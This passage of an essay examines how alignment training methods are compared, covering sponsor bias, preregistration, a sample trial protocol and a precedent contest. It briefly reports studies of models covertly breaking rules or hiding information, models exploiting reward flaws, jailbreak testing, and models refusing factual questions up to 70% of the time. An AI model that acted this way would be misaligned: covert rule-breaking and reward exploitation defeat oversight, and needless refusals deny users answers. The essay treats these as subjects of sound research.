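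In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, applied the method to covert behaviour such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. They compared each model with the same model without the extra training, which is a much cleaner no-treatment control than GPT-4o was for o1. The comparison is good evidence that the training changed behaviour on the tests, but it doesn't establish whether the model needed to reason about rules, since ordinary SFT on the same number of well-behaved examples might also have cut the rate.

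Apollo's involvement helps with outcome measurement, because the people who benefit from a low rate did not do all the measuring. It helps less with the choice of comparator, which depended on what OpenAI trained. Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice and honeypots, by Kutasov and colleagues, went further by comparing several kinds of training data on one starting model. But Anthropic made the data, trained the models being compared and ran the audit.

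Outsiders can check only part of such work. They can send their own prompts to a released model and see whether it behaves as the company says, but they can't train the same starting model with another method, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights or training data of these models. They also can't see how many settings the company tried in each arm, or which comparisons it ran but never published.

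### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic ran its alignment tests on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI ran its own on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves.

The results did not simply favour whoever ran the tests. Anthropic found o3 about as well behaved as its own models, or better, but was more worried about how readily GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at choosing which instructions to follow when they conflicted, but less resistant than o3 to some jailbreaks. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

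This is useful evidence about those models, and findings that go against the tester's interest deserve some extra trust. But it is very weak evidence about training methods. If o3 behaves better than Claude Opus 4 on a test, the cause could be deliberative alignment, pretraining data, model size, the amount of reinforcement learning or the people who wrote the examples.

Neither company could have fixed this by testing more thoroughly, because comparing the methods requires applying both to the same starting model. The companies could exchange training recipes, which they have commercial reasons not to do, or each apply its method to the same open model. An open model may be weaker than their own, so the result might not carry over, but outsiders could repeat the trial.

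### Does a shared employer end neutrality?

No published study appears to have measured whether the authors' employer predicts which alignment training method wins, as research on sponsor bias has done in medicine. Such a study would need to record whose method was in each arm, for the reason Bero's statin trials illustrate, and it would need far more data than the 19 results above. If a method won 90% of the comparisons run by its own company and 60% of the others, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 29 independent comparisons of each kind.

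Without such a study, we have only individual cases, which suggest that the employer is a poor guide. *PORT*'s three authors had all worked at the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. That gave them a reason to want Falcon to improve, but none to prefer DPO to KTO. Several of Geng's co-authors worked at the Allen Institute for AI, where one of them had helped write the Tülu 3 recipe, which also uses DPO. So they had ties to DPO and considerable practice running it, yet their main result was that cheap data matched the institute's own, more expensive data.

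A stronger connection doesn't always produce a favourable result either. *Generalized Preference Optimization*, which compared offline losses, had ten authors, six of whom had also introduced IPO. They were not neutral about IPO, but they still reported that it behaved much like the other losses.

A shared employer should therefore count as a reason to examine a comparison more closely, but not to dismiss it. It matters more when the company sells a model trained with one of the methods, or when a method's inventors work in the same office as the people running the trial. The same applies at universities, where a supervisor may have invented one of the methods.

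### The case for letting inventors run their own method

If inventors know best how to run their own method, the drop from 3 of 3 to 4 of 13 may be due as much to other people's inexperience with it as to the inventors' bias.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Li ran SimPO with a very low β, and the ORPO arm in Lahlou's team's comparison barely trained. SimPO is also easy to ruin with a bad setting. *ξ-DPO* used it to train Pythia 2.8B on pairs of similar quality, and at β = 2 the win rate was 49.5% with a margin γ of 1 but only 3.2% with a margin of 6. The paper was promoting a method with fewer settings, so it had a reason to show an extreme case. SimPO's inventors would never have chosen that margin, but someone new to the method might.

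Whether such failures should count against a method depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. A team that has never used either method might choose poor settings for whichever one it picks, so a method that only its inventors can run well is a worse choice for that team than the paper that introduced it implies.

Expertise also can't explain every reversal. It can explain why a method does badly when outsiders guess its settings, but not when they use the inventors' own. Geng and colleagues searched close to the ranges in the SimPO paper and still found SimPO slightly behind, while Gorbatovski's team tuned both methods thoroughly and found SimPO 0.8 points ahead. These are probably the two fairest tests of SimPO in the table. The winner differed, but the average difference in both was about a point, well below the 6.4 points in the paper that introduced SimPO.

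## Preregistration

Readers of a finished comparison usually can't tell which choices the researchers made before they saw the results. On one starting model, for example, the new method in *ξ-DPO* beat DPO on length-controlled win rate but not on raw win rate. A team that sees both numbers before choosing its main outcome can find a plausible reason to choose the one that favors its method.

Preregistration means making a dated record of a study's question, design and analysis before anyone knows its results. *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) describes it as researchers writing down what they are going to do and what they expect to find. They usually file the plan with a website such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which time-stamps it and lets them keep it private until they choose to release it.

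People often confuse preregistration with three related practices. In a *registered report*, reviewers judge the plan and the journal accepts the paper before the experiment, so a disappointing result can't prevent publication. Ordinary preregistration doesn't involve reviewers or guarantee publication. A *results database* collects the findings of finished trials, whether or not a journal publishes them. It would help fill in the missing trials that may explain most of the sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data, but it can't show whether investigators switched outcomes unless the original plan is also available. *Releasing code* lets other people repeat the published analysis, but it doesn't show them the unreported analyses that the team tried first.

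### Ten chances to win

Suppose that two training methods are equally good and a team compares them on ten independent benchmarks, each with the usual 5% threshold. The chance of at least one significant difference is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} = 40\%$$

Half of these false alarms favour the rival method, so the chance that at least one benchmark significantly favours the team's own method is $1 - 0.975^{10}$, or 22%. Ten benchmarks is realistic, since Geng's team used 11. Real benchmarks overlap in what they measure, which lowers the risk a little. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 29%, and the chance of at least one in favour of the team's own method falls to about 14%.

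The team can also choose among saved checkpoints and prompt wordings. Three checkpoints and two wordings turn ten comparisons into 60. If all 60 were independent, the chance of a significant win for the team's method would be 78%. Scores from one training run resemble each other, so the true chance is between 22% and 78%. Readers could correct for the number of comparisons if they knew there had been 60, but they can't learn that from a paper that reports only one.

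### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

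Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the investigators had been free to make that their main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the 25 could have claimed success, which is close to the rate in the earlier trials. If each trial had measured ten independent outcomes and no treatment had a real effect, only 22% of trials would have shown a significant benefit on any of them. These trials therefore probably measured more than ten outcomes, or some of the benefits were real.

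Kaplan and Irvin say they can't infer cause, because registration began for every trial at about the same time, along with other changes. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials. Of the 25 later trials, 18 had started before the registry opened in 2000, so their investigators must have registered them partway through.

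Tougher comparators and tougher outcomes explain the fall in positive results less well. The share of trials with a placebo comparator barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so comparators aren't the reason. Outcomes did become tougher. About half of the early trials had a surrogate such as blood pressure or artery width as their primary outcome, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. But among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit and only 1 of 21 later ones did, so the fall is about as steep without the surrogates. Registration remains a plausible cause of part of the fall, but how large a part can't be determined from these data.

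### Registered reports in psychology

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% is suspicious even without the comparison. If a share $t$ of the tested hypotheses is true, studies have 80% power, and false hypotheses pass 5% of the time, the expected rate of positive results is

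$$0.8\,t + 0.05\,(1-t)$$

With 80% power, the rate of positive results can't exceed 80%, even if psychologists only test true hypotheses. A rate of 44% requires 52% of the hypotheses to be true, which seems believable. Some combination of unpublished failures and flexible analysis must therefore have inflated the rate in ordinary papers, unless their studies had far more than 80% power.

The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because researchers chose which format to use. Someone with a doubtful idea has more reason to want a guarantee of publication, which would lower the success rate of registered reports even if the format did not change how people did their research. Scheel and colleagues call less publication bias, fewer false positives or both only a "plausible factor". Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with a promise to publish, so the 52-point gap is weak evidence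 of what a time-stamped plan would do alone.

### Registered outcomes that went missing

A plan is useful only if someone compares it with the paper. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. All five journals had endorsed a guideline that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

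Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one discrepancy between their planned and reported outcomes. The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes that were not identified as new. The researchers wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of these letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

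Some of these discrepancies may be harmless. The average trial had 12 secondary outcomes, and leaving out one was enough to count. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge whether a change made the treatment look better, so their figures measure broken commitments, not bias. They cite an earlier review in which switching favoured significant results in half of the trials checked for this. They also had no unregistered trials for comparison, so the study can't show whether registration had improved anything, although nobody could have found the switches without the registered plans.

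Checking each trial took one to seven hours, more than most peer reviewers would spend on it. The researchers also added two unplanned outcomes to their own study and disclosed them, which is all the guideline requires.

### The workshops at NeurIPS

Machine learning researchers began with registered reports, which they called preregistration. *The pre-registration experiment* (Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues, 2020) announced a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, after a small trial in computer vision in 2019. Authors submitted a plan without results, reviewers decided whether the experiment was worth doing, and the authors then ran it. The organisers complained that the field rewards beating the best published score, so researchers leave out their failures and other groups unknowingly repeat them.

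The proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2021), contain 23 finished papers. About six of the abstracts report that the idea failed or brought no clear gain. For example, three features borrowed from the cerebellum didn't make a network harder to fool, and a part-quantum game player made no progress on two Atari games. At least one paper, on tracking objects in video, confirmed its registered hypothesis. Several other abstracts describe only the plan, so the papers themselves may report more failures.

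Six out of 23 is a lot compared with Boulesteix's survey, where none of the 43 papers found its new method worse than existing ones. The topics differ, and people who volunteer for such a workshop may be unusually willing to admit failure. Still, the failures were published, which was the main aim.

The 2021 workshop went less well than the previous year's. Its website, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, lists ten accepted proposals, with results due by May 2022. Only three became papers in the proceedings, including Thodoroff, Li and Lawrence's *Benchmarking Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Accepting proposals in advance removes the fear of rejection, but it doesn't ensure that researchers finish the work after the workshop. Because the proposals are public, readers can at least see which seven projects are missing. None of the projects in either year compared alignment training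 methods.

### A plan in two stages

Researchers can register a drug trial before the first patient enrols, but in machine learning they need to train and adjust a model before they know exactly what they will test. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes registering the plan in two stages. Before any training, researchers record the question, the outcome, how they will construct the test data, the measure of success and the baselines. After tuning, but before they touch the test data, they record the final model, its settings and seeds, and anything they have changed since the first stage.

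The first stage matters because the choice of outcome can determine the conclusion even when nobody misuses the test data. In an earlier study by Hofman and others, a model predicted whether a social media post would get at least ten reposts with nearly 100% accuracy. Few posts get that many, so guessing "no" is nearly always correct. When the same kind of model had to predict the number of reposts, it explained only about 35% of the variation.

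Hofman and colleagues watched six doctoral students each spend 90 minutes using the template to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Five saw benefits in it. During model training, one student came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the one they had registered. But when asked what they would do about a disappointing final score, three students described going back to the test data in ways that would bias the result unless they reported it. The study had only six students and no control group, so it is evidence that the template is usable but offers little evidence that it makes results more accurate.

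### Preregistered experiments on language models

Several teams preregistered experiments on language models in 2026, and two of these experiments used alignment training methods. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) studied training on preference pairs that adapt answers to a user's variety of language. The team froze its plan on 1 October, before the main runs, and later released it with a list of deviations. For instance, the team used 287 requests instead of 300 and added a dose to its repeated DPO runs. It also left out a planned step in calculating its confidence intervals, then checked that all ten main contrasts would have stayed above zero with the step included.

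*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested ways to stop models from exploiting flaws in their reward during training with GRPO. The results of its preregistered pilot experiment did not support the team's predictions. The team later predicted, before each of 16 training runs, whether exploitation would end up below 2% or at 10% or more, and was right 13 times. The three misses fell between the thresholds, at 2.2%, 3.4% and 7.9%. If the team had not fixed the thresholds beforehand, it could easily have called 2.2% a success.

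The other studies tested existing models. *Propensity Inference* (2026), on what influences models' behaviour, dropped three models from its registered list because they cost too much to run. *IatroBench* (2026), on harmful omissions in medical answers, lists each registered test beside the one the team ran. The team had registered a plan to exclude empty answers, but its main analysis scored GPT-5.2's empty answers as severe harm. Under the registered rule, the first hypothesis held for five of the six models, and GPT-5.2 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.08). Counting an empty answer as harmful is defensible, but readers can see that this choice affected the result only because the team had registered a different rule.

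None of these studies was designed to determine which of two established alignment training methods is better, and no preregistered trial of that kind seems to exist yet.

### "Exploration is most of the work"

The most common objection is that researchers can't plan discoveries. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), a dialogue between two invented philosophers, gives the example of a paper on a multilingual model. The researchers found that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structure, and could hardly have known beforehand which of many features would matter. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) also considers medical-style preregistration impractical for developing models, and suggests regularly releasing new test data instead.

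The usual reply is that exploration doesn't need registering if the paper labels it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how different models represent the same data, distinguishes among predictions the team froze before scoring, exploratory analyses, and claims the team formulated after seeing a result. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) used a pilot to write four hypotheses, then tested them on small language models with five seeds in each of nine training conditions. New test data also helps, but a team can still choose a weak comparator or a convenient outcome.

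Inventing a training method is nearly all exploration. "Our method beats DPO" is a claim that someone can test afterwards, and it is the part that other people rely on. The objection does have some force as a warning about incentives. If reviewers treat registration as a badge of quality, students may avoid open-ended work, as one of Søgaard's philosophers fears. (The other says he would welcome it.)

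### "Anyone can run it in secret first"

A machine learning team can run a trial in secret and then register it, which a drug company can't easily do. At the prices Li reports, a trial of two methods on a 1.5B model, with five runs per method, costs about $10 in processor time. If the methods are equal, a team has a 2.5% chance of a significant win in each trial, so 28 secret trials, costing about $280 in total, would give it slightly better than even odds of at least one.

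A team could run secret pilots and then register whichever plan gave the best result. A time stamp can't prevent this, but the plan can depend on something that doesn't exist yet. The team could commit to taking its random seeds from a future public lottery draw, or ask someone else to write the test prompts after registration. Luck in a pilot would then not carry over to the trial. Pilots could still teach the team which datasets suit its method, so it is better if someone else picks the datasets too.

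In a dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, one philosopher notes that a strict rule of registering before data collection would allow only one registered study per dataset. The other answers that more new test sets would be a good thing. Creating new test sets is fairly practical for alignment training methods, since a few hundred new prompts cost much less than a new group of patients for a medical trial.

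A team could also register many plans privately and release only the one that worked. A registry that eventually publishes every plan would solve this. Medical trial registries make their entries public, so readers can count the trials that were registered but never reported.

### "It will be out of date by then"

The objection that preregistration is too slow is right about registered reports. In the 2021 workshop, authors submitted plans on 19 September, heard back on 22 October and had until May to deliver results. A starting model could easily be two generations old by then.

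Preregistration can be as simple as a time-stamped plan, which can take an afternoon to write. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) froze the plan for its third study on 26 October and dated the analysis 28 October. Instead of naming a model, a plan can give a rule for choosing one, such as using the most downloaded open model below ten billion parameters on the day training begins. The plan then doesn't have to change if a new release means a different model is used.

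### "A company won't reveal its plans"

A company can preregister its plan without publishing it straight away. It computes a *hash* of the plan, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the file, and publishes only that. Nobody can recover the plan from the hash. When the company later releases the plan, anyone can compute the hash again and check that it matches the published one.

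The date of a preregistered plan must be recorded somewhere the research team doesn't control. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* gives a hash of its plan but acknowledges that only the team's private repository records when the plan was frozen. Readers can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is the same file, but they have to trust the team about the date. Posting the hash publicly on the day of the freeze would have been free and would have let readers verify the date.

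A company that posts a hash of its trial plan can withhold the plan and results if its method loses, and outsiders will then learn only that some trial took place. That is still more than they know now about the comparisons OpenAI and Anthropic run and don't release.

### What a plan can fix

Researchers can't know the best learning rate before tuning, but they can register how they will search for it. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests registering the tuning algorithm instead of the settings. The same approach works for much of an alignment comparison, where the team can set a rule beforehand even though it can't know the result.

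| Part of the trial | Fixed before training | Known only later |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Methods, comparator, starting models, data | Faults in the code |
| Dose | Search range, runs per arm, rule for picking the winner | The settings that win, the KL divergence they produce |
| Outcome | Primary measure, judge model, prompt wording, which checkpoint counts | Whether the judge model is still available |
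| Failures | What happens to a collapsed run | Which runs collapse |
| Analysis | Number of seeds, statistical test, margin | How much scores vary between seeds |

The team can use the second stage of Hofman's template to record the winning settings before the final test. The other entries in the right-hand column will sometimes require a change of plan. Li discovered only after the runs that the seeds had no effect, and no sensible plan would have required him to leave that fault in place. The team should make the change, say when and why, and where possible also report the registered analysis, as *IatroBench* does.

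Writing the analysis down also exposes mistakes while they are still easy to fix. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* planned to compare two conditions across five paired seeds with a test that ranks the differences. With five pairs, the smallest p-value this test can give is 1/32 (0.031) if the hypothesis specifies a direction, and 0.0625 if it doesn't. At the 5% level, the directional test passes only if all five seeds differ in the predicted direction, and the non-directional test can never pass. Anyone who reads such a plan beforehand can spot the problem and add a sixth seed.

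## A trial protocol worked through

Suppose a team has developed a preference-training method and wants to know whether it reduces harmful compliance more than well-tuned DPO and online reinforcement learning do, without causing more needless refusals. The protocol in the table would answer that question. The method, pilot results and training times are invented for illustration. In the pilot, the starting models helped with 30% of harmful requests. After DPO, they helped with 12% of harmful requests and refused 6% of harmless ones. The DPO-trained models' rate of harmful compliance had a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across seeds.

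| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average difference in harmful compliance between the new method and each comparator, across four named starting models, with the same number of tuning runs for every method |
| Starting models | SFT versions of open models from two families, each at about 8 and 30 billion parameters |
| Comparators | DPO, and RLOO (the multi-answer version of REINFORCE) |
| Shared data | 40,000 preference pairs for each starting model, written by that model; RLOO's reward model learns from the same pairs |
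| Tuning | 27 runs per arm on each starting model, scored on a separate validation set |
| Dose | Three bands of KL divergence from the starting model: 1–3, 3–8 and 8–20; the middle band decides the result |
| Primary outcome | Share of 2,000 harmful test requests that the trained model helps with |
| Needless refusals | Non-inferiority on 2,000 harmless test requests, with a margin of 2 points |
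| Judge | A model unrelated to the starting models and to the source of the preference labels, checked against human raters |
| Analysis | Random letters in place of the arms' names; 97.5% confidence intervals |
| Stopping rule | A fixed number of runs, with one blinded check of the spread |

Each arm has 27 tuning runs, nine aimed at each band. The winner in a band is the run with the lowest harmful compliance among those that refuse at most 8% of harmless validation requests. This limit stops a run from winning by refusing everything. The team registers the winning settings and uses them to train new models with new seeds. A final run that falls outside its target band is still analysed in that band, just as clinical trials usually analyse patients in the arm they were assigned to, whatever happened later (an *intention-to-treat* analysis).

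A collapsed model that produces gibberish never helps anyone do harm, so it would get a perfect score on the primary outcome. The plan therefore assigns a collapsed run its starting model's rate of harmful compliance and counts gibberish answers to harmless requests as refusals. One collapse among 12 runs would raise an arm's average refusal rate by almost 8 percentage points. That is a reasonable penalty for the new method, but a collapse in the DPO arm would make it too easy for the new method to pass the refusal comparison, so the team also reports the results without collapsed runs.

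### Twelve runs per arm

The smallest difference that matters is 2 points. The new method faces two comparators, so each comparison gets half of the usual 5% threshold, which raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.24. For 80% power, the number of runs per arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(2.24+0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{2^2} = 10.7$$

This rounds up to 11, and we add one more run because the spread has to be estimated from the trial itself. The 12 runs are three seeds on each of the four starting models. In the two outer bands, each starting model gets one final run per arm, which is enough to sketch a dose-response curve but not to test it.

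These runs support a claim about the four named models on these test requests. If the new method's true advantage also varied between starting models with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error for a claim about starting models in general would rise from 0.61 to 0.97 points. Because there are only four models from which to estimate that variation, the new method would need to lead by about 4 points to reach significance.

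The 80% power also applies to each test separately. If refusals vary between seeds as much as harmful compliance does, the refusal test has 80% power when the methods truly refuse equally often. Assuming the two outcomes are independent, a method with a real 2-point advantage and no extra refusals would pass both tests against one comparator only about 64% of the time. A fourth seed on each starting model would raise that chance to about 84%.

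The pilot may have underestimated the spread. Chang's team found a standard deviation of 2.1 points between alignment seeds on its jailbreak measure. With that much spread, this trial would need about 22 runs per arm. So after two seeds have been run on every starting model, the analyst calculates the spread within arms, without seeing any arm's average, and adds seeds if necessary, up to six per model. Nobody tests which arm is ahead until all the runs are finished. Testing after each of five equal batches, and stopping at the first significant result, would raise the false-alarm rate for one comparison from 5% to about 14%.

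### Looking for the judge's missed cases

Suppose that the judge catches 92% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of safe ones, and that DPO and the new method both help with 12% of harmful requests. DPO's measured rate would be 13.7%. If the new method's answers tend to open with a polite refusal and then help anyway, the judge might catch only 80% of its harmful answers. The new method's measured rate would then be 12.2%, which is 1.4 points better than DPO's even though the true rates are equal.

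To find this problem, human raters have to read mainly answers that the judge passed as safe. Among 1,000 such answers from each arm, they would find about 11 harmful ones from DPO and 27 from the new method. Two raters each reading 1,000 answers from each of the three arms, at a minute per answer, would need 100 hours in total. They should not know which arm an answer came from or how the judge rated it. If the judge's error rates differ between arms, the team corrects each arm's score using that arm's own rates.

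### The bill, and what to cut

The trial needs 384 training runs. The table uses the same training time for the new method as for DPO, and four times that for RLOO because RLOO generates answers during training. These times are guesses, though 8 hours for a small DPO run is close to the 6 hours that Li's 7B runs took.

| Starting models | One DPO or new-method run (H100-hours) | One RLOO run (H100-hours) | Runs per arm on each model | Total (H100-hours) |
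|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 8B | 8 | 32 | 27 tuning + 5 final | 3,072 |
| Two at 30B | 40 | 160 | 27 tuning + 5 final | 15,360 |

Adding 20% for reward models, test answers and judging brings the total to about 22,100 hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November, so the trial would cost about $65,000, plus the raters' pay. The fourth seed on each model would add about $2,000 and should be the first use of any spare money.

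The price depends on where and when the team rents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week in October, so the bill could range from $61,000 to $78,000. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that one measure of the H100 price had risen 22% in a month. A team that registers its plan before renting the processors should keep some money in reserve.

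If the budget is halved, using fewer seeds saves almost nothing, because most of the cost is in tuning.

| Cut | Training hours saved | Effect on the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Half the seeds in the middle band | 5% | The smallest reliably detectable difference rises from 2 points to about 3 |
| One family of starting models | 50% | The conclusion covers only the other family |
| 9 tuning runs instead of 27 | 56% | Every arm is more likely to miss its best settings |
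| The RLOO arm | 67% | Half of the question goes unanswered |

Dropping a family is the best of these cuts, because it narrows the conclusion without making it less reliable. The two remaining models need six seeds each to keep 12 runs per arm. The team can partly offset the extra seeds by skipping the final runs in the outer bands and describing those bands from the tuning runs alone. The total comes to 52% of the original.

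### AlgoPerf

The closest precedent is AlgoPerf, a contest between algorithms for training neural networks. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, which ten teams entered. It had eight main tasks, such as recognising speech, translating text and classifying images. On each task, an algorithm had to train a model to a target score as quickly as possible on a machine with eight V100 processors. Entrants could change the training algorithm but not the model. An algorithm that did not reach the target within the time limit got no credit for that task.

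The contest had two sets of tuning rules. Under the first, entrants had to supply one search range or one list of five settings for all tasks. The organisers tried five settings on each task and kept the fastest run. They repeated this with five seeds and took the median time. Under the second, called self-tuning, an algorithm got no outside tuning, and any time it spent adjusting its own settings counted as training time.

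The organisers also created six *held-out workloads*, which were versions of the main tasks with alterations such as a different activation function. They drew these at random after entries closed. An algorithm that failed an altered task lost its credit for the original task.

Distributed Shampoo won under the first rules and trained 28% faster on average than a tuned baseline. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning contest and was 8% faster than that contest's baseline. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight main tasks, but it was more reliable than its rivals. No entry reached the target on every task. The choice of tasks mattered a little. If the organisers had left out the task of predicting molecular properties, a different version of Schedule-Free AdamW would have won under the first rules. Leaving out any other single task would not have changed the winner.

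Ignoring the held-out workloads would have swapped just two entries in the ranking. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend dropping these workloads because they take so much computing and engineering work, but add that they may have discouraged entrants from overfitting to the public tasks. Comparing rankings can't detect that benefit. In an alignment trial, new test requests written after every arm's settings are final discourage overfitting with much less computing and engineering work.

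Fixed hardware was essential in AlgoPerf because the contest measured time. It matters less when a trial measures behaviour, but software can still create accidental differences between arms. The organisers found that JAX and PyTorch, the two frameworks in the contest, start the same kind of layer with different random weights by default. An alignment trial should therefore run all its arms in one codebase if possible.

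AlgoPerf used about 49,240 machine-hours, or 394,000 processor-hours. That is roughly 18 times as many processor-hours as the imaginary trial, though AlgoPerf ran on much slower processors.

### An arm that wasn't what its label said

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a later self-tuning round with 13 entries and nine tasks, one of them language modelling. Schedule-Free AdamW won again. An entry using AdEMAMix, a method that adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, came second. It phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the average had almost no effect and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. Another AdEMAMix entry, in which the average did take effect, came twelfth.

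Each arm of the alignment trial should log how much its distinctive part contributes to training. If the new method adds a term to DPO's loss and the winning settings shrink that term to nearly zero, the trial has effectively compared DPO with itself, and anyone who reads only the names on the leaderboard will credit the wrong method.

The researchers also tried 100 settings each for several methods, including NAdamW (a variant of AdamW) and Muon. They scored each method by its speed relative to the time limit. With one setting for all nine tasks, NAdamW scored 0.99 and Muon 0.93. With the best setting for each task, Muon scored 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51. Muon is therefore better for someone who can tune on every task, while NAdamW is slightly better for someone who can't. The imaginary trial tunes on each starting model separately, so it would show which method is best with tuning, not without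 it.

### Who should run the trial

One option is a neutral team. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (Van Mechelen, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2018) recommends that such a team be, as a group, about equally familiar with all the methods and spend equal time implementing, tuning and debugging each one. Few teams know a new method as well as they know DPO, and inexperience can hurt a method's results. In the later AlgoPerf round, the same implementation of Muon scored 0.31 with the settings from one entry and 0.42 with those from another. A neutral team can consult the inventors, as Spangher's team did, but it still decides what to do with their advice.

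AlgoPerf let each method's advocates prepare their own entry. This makes use of their expertise, and a losing team can't easily blame someone else's tuning. But a limit of 27 official runs doesn't cover the hundreds that advocates may have done beforehand. The organisers can reduce this advantage by releasing the training data only when the tuning period begins. They may also have trouble finding an advocate for DPO, since its inventors have little to gain from defending a method from 2023. A team that uses DPO in its own models would be a good substitute, and the organisers should pay it.

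AlgoPerf did not fully separate its organisers from its entrants. George Dahl of Google and Mike Rabbat of Meta both helped write the 2025 paper. Dahl was also on the team behind two of Google's entries, which came third and fifth under the first rules, and Rabbat was on the winning team. The 2026 report shares two authors with the paper that introduced Schedule-Free AdamW. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf* explains that, for fairness, the organisers excluded some entries from the prize money, such as those from the working group's chairs or their organisations, and that all entries and training logs are public. The score was a measured time, which left little room for favouritism in the measurement. A judge has to score harmful compliance, so the same overlap would be a bigger problem in an alignment trial.

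### Rivals who design the trial together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree run a study together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the approach out of frustration with debates in which each side cited only evidence that suited it. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps. The rivals identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, collect it together, and publish the results jointly, whichever side they support.

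*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports responses from 29 researchers who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations. Most found them harder than ordinary projects, mainly because of long discussions about methods. Serious conflicts were rare, and most participants thought the results were of higher quality than usual. One participant's group avoided arguments about the analysis by leaving it to a neutral co-author. These responses are probably too favorable, because Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, and those who did reply were rating their own work.

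The projects rarely produced a clear winner. One large example tested two theories of consciousness, global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Leading supporters of both theories were among the authors. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the study had 256 participants, and supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as passing or failing. Neither theory's central prediction fully held up, and the group did not declare a winner. Supporters of the workspace theory then published their own interpretation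 of the data.

Rivals in an alignment trial have a simpler disagreement than researchers interpreting brain activity, because they are predicting a difference between two percentages. They can still argue afterwards about what the difference means, so they should write down beforehand what each side will concede under each possible result, including one where no method wins.

Critics also say that these collaborations are too slow and expensive. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* points out that each such project in that field takes years and tests only a few of more than two dozen theories. Speed is less of a problem for training methods, since 64 H100s could do all the computing in the imaginary trial in about two weeks. It is harder to get both sides to want the collaboration, which *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* emphasises is necessary.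 Inventors whose papers already report a win have little reason to risk that result in a joint trial. Journals could give them a reason by accepting the trial as a registered report.

The best arrangement is probably for rivals to agree on the design and tune their own arms, and for people with no stake in the result to do the rest.

| Role | Who fills it | Decides | Must not see |
|---|---|---|---|
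| Advocates | One team for each method | Their own search ranges and code | Test requests; other arms' tuning results |
| Operator | Neutral engineers | When a run has collapsed, by the registered rule | Test results |
| Test keeper | Someone outside all the teams | The test requests; keeps the key to the arms' letters | Tuning results |
| Analyst | A neutral statistician | Questions the plan left open | The key, until the analysis is final |
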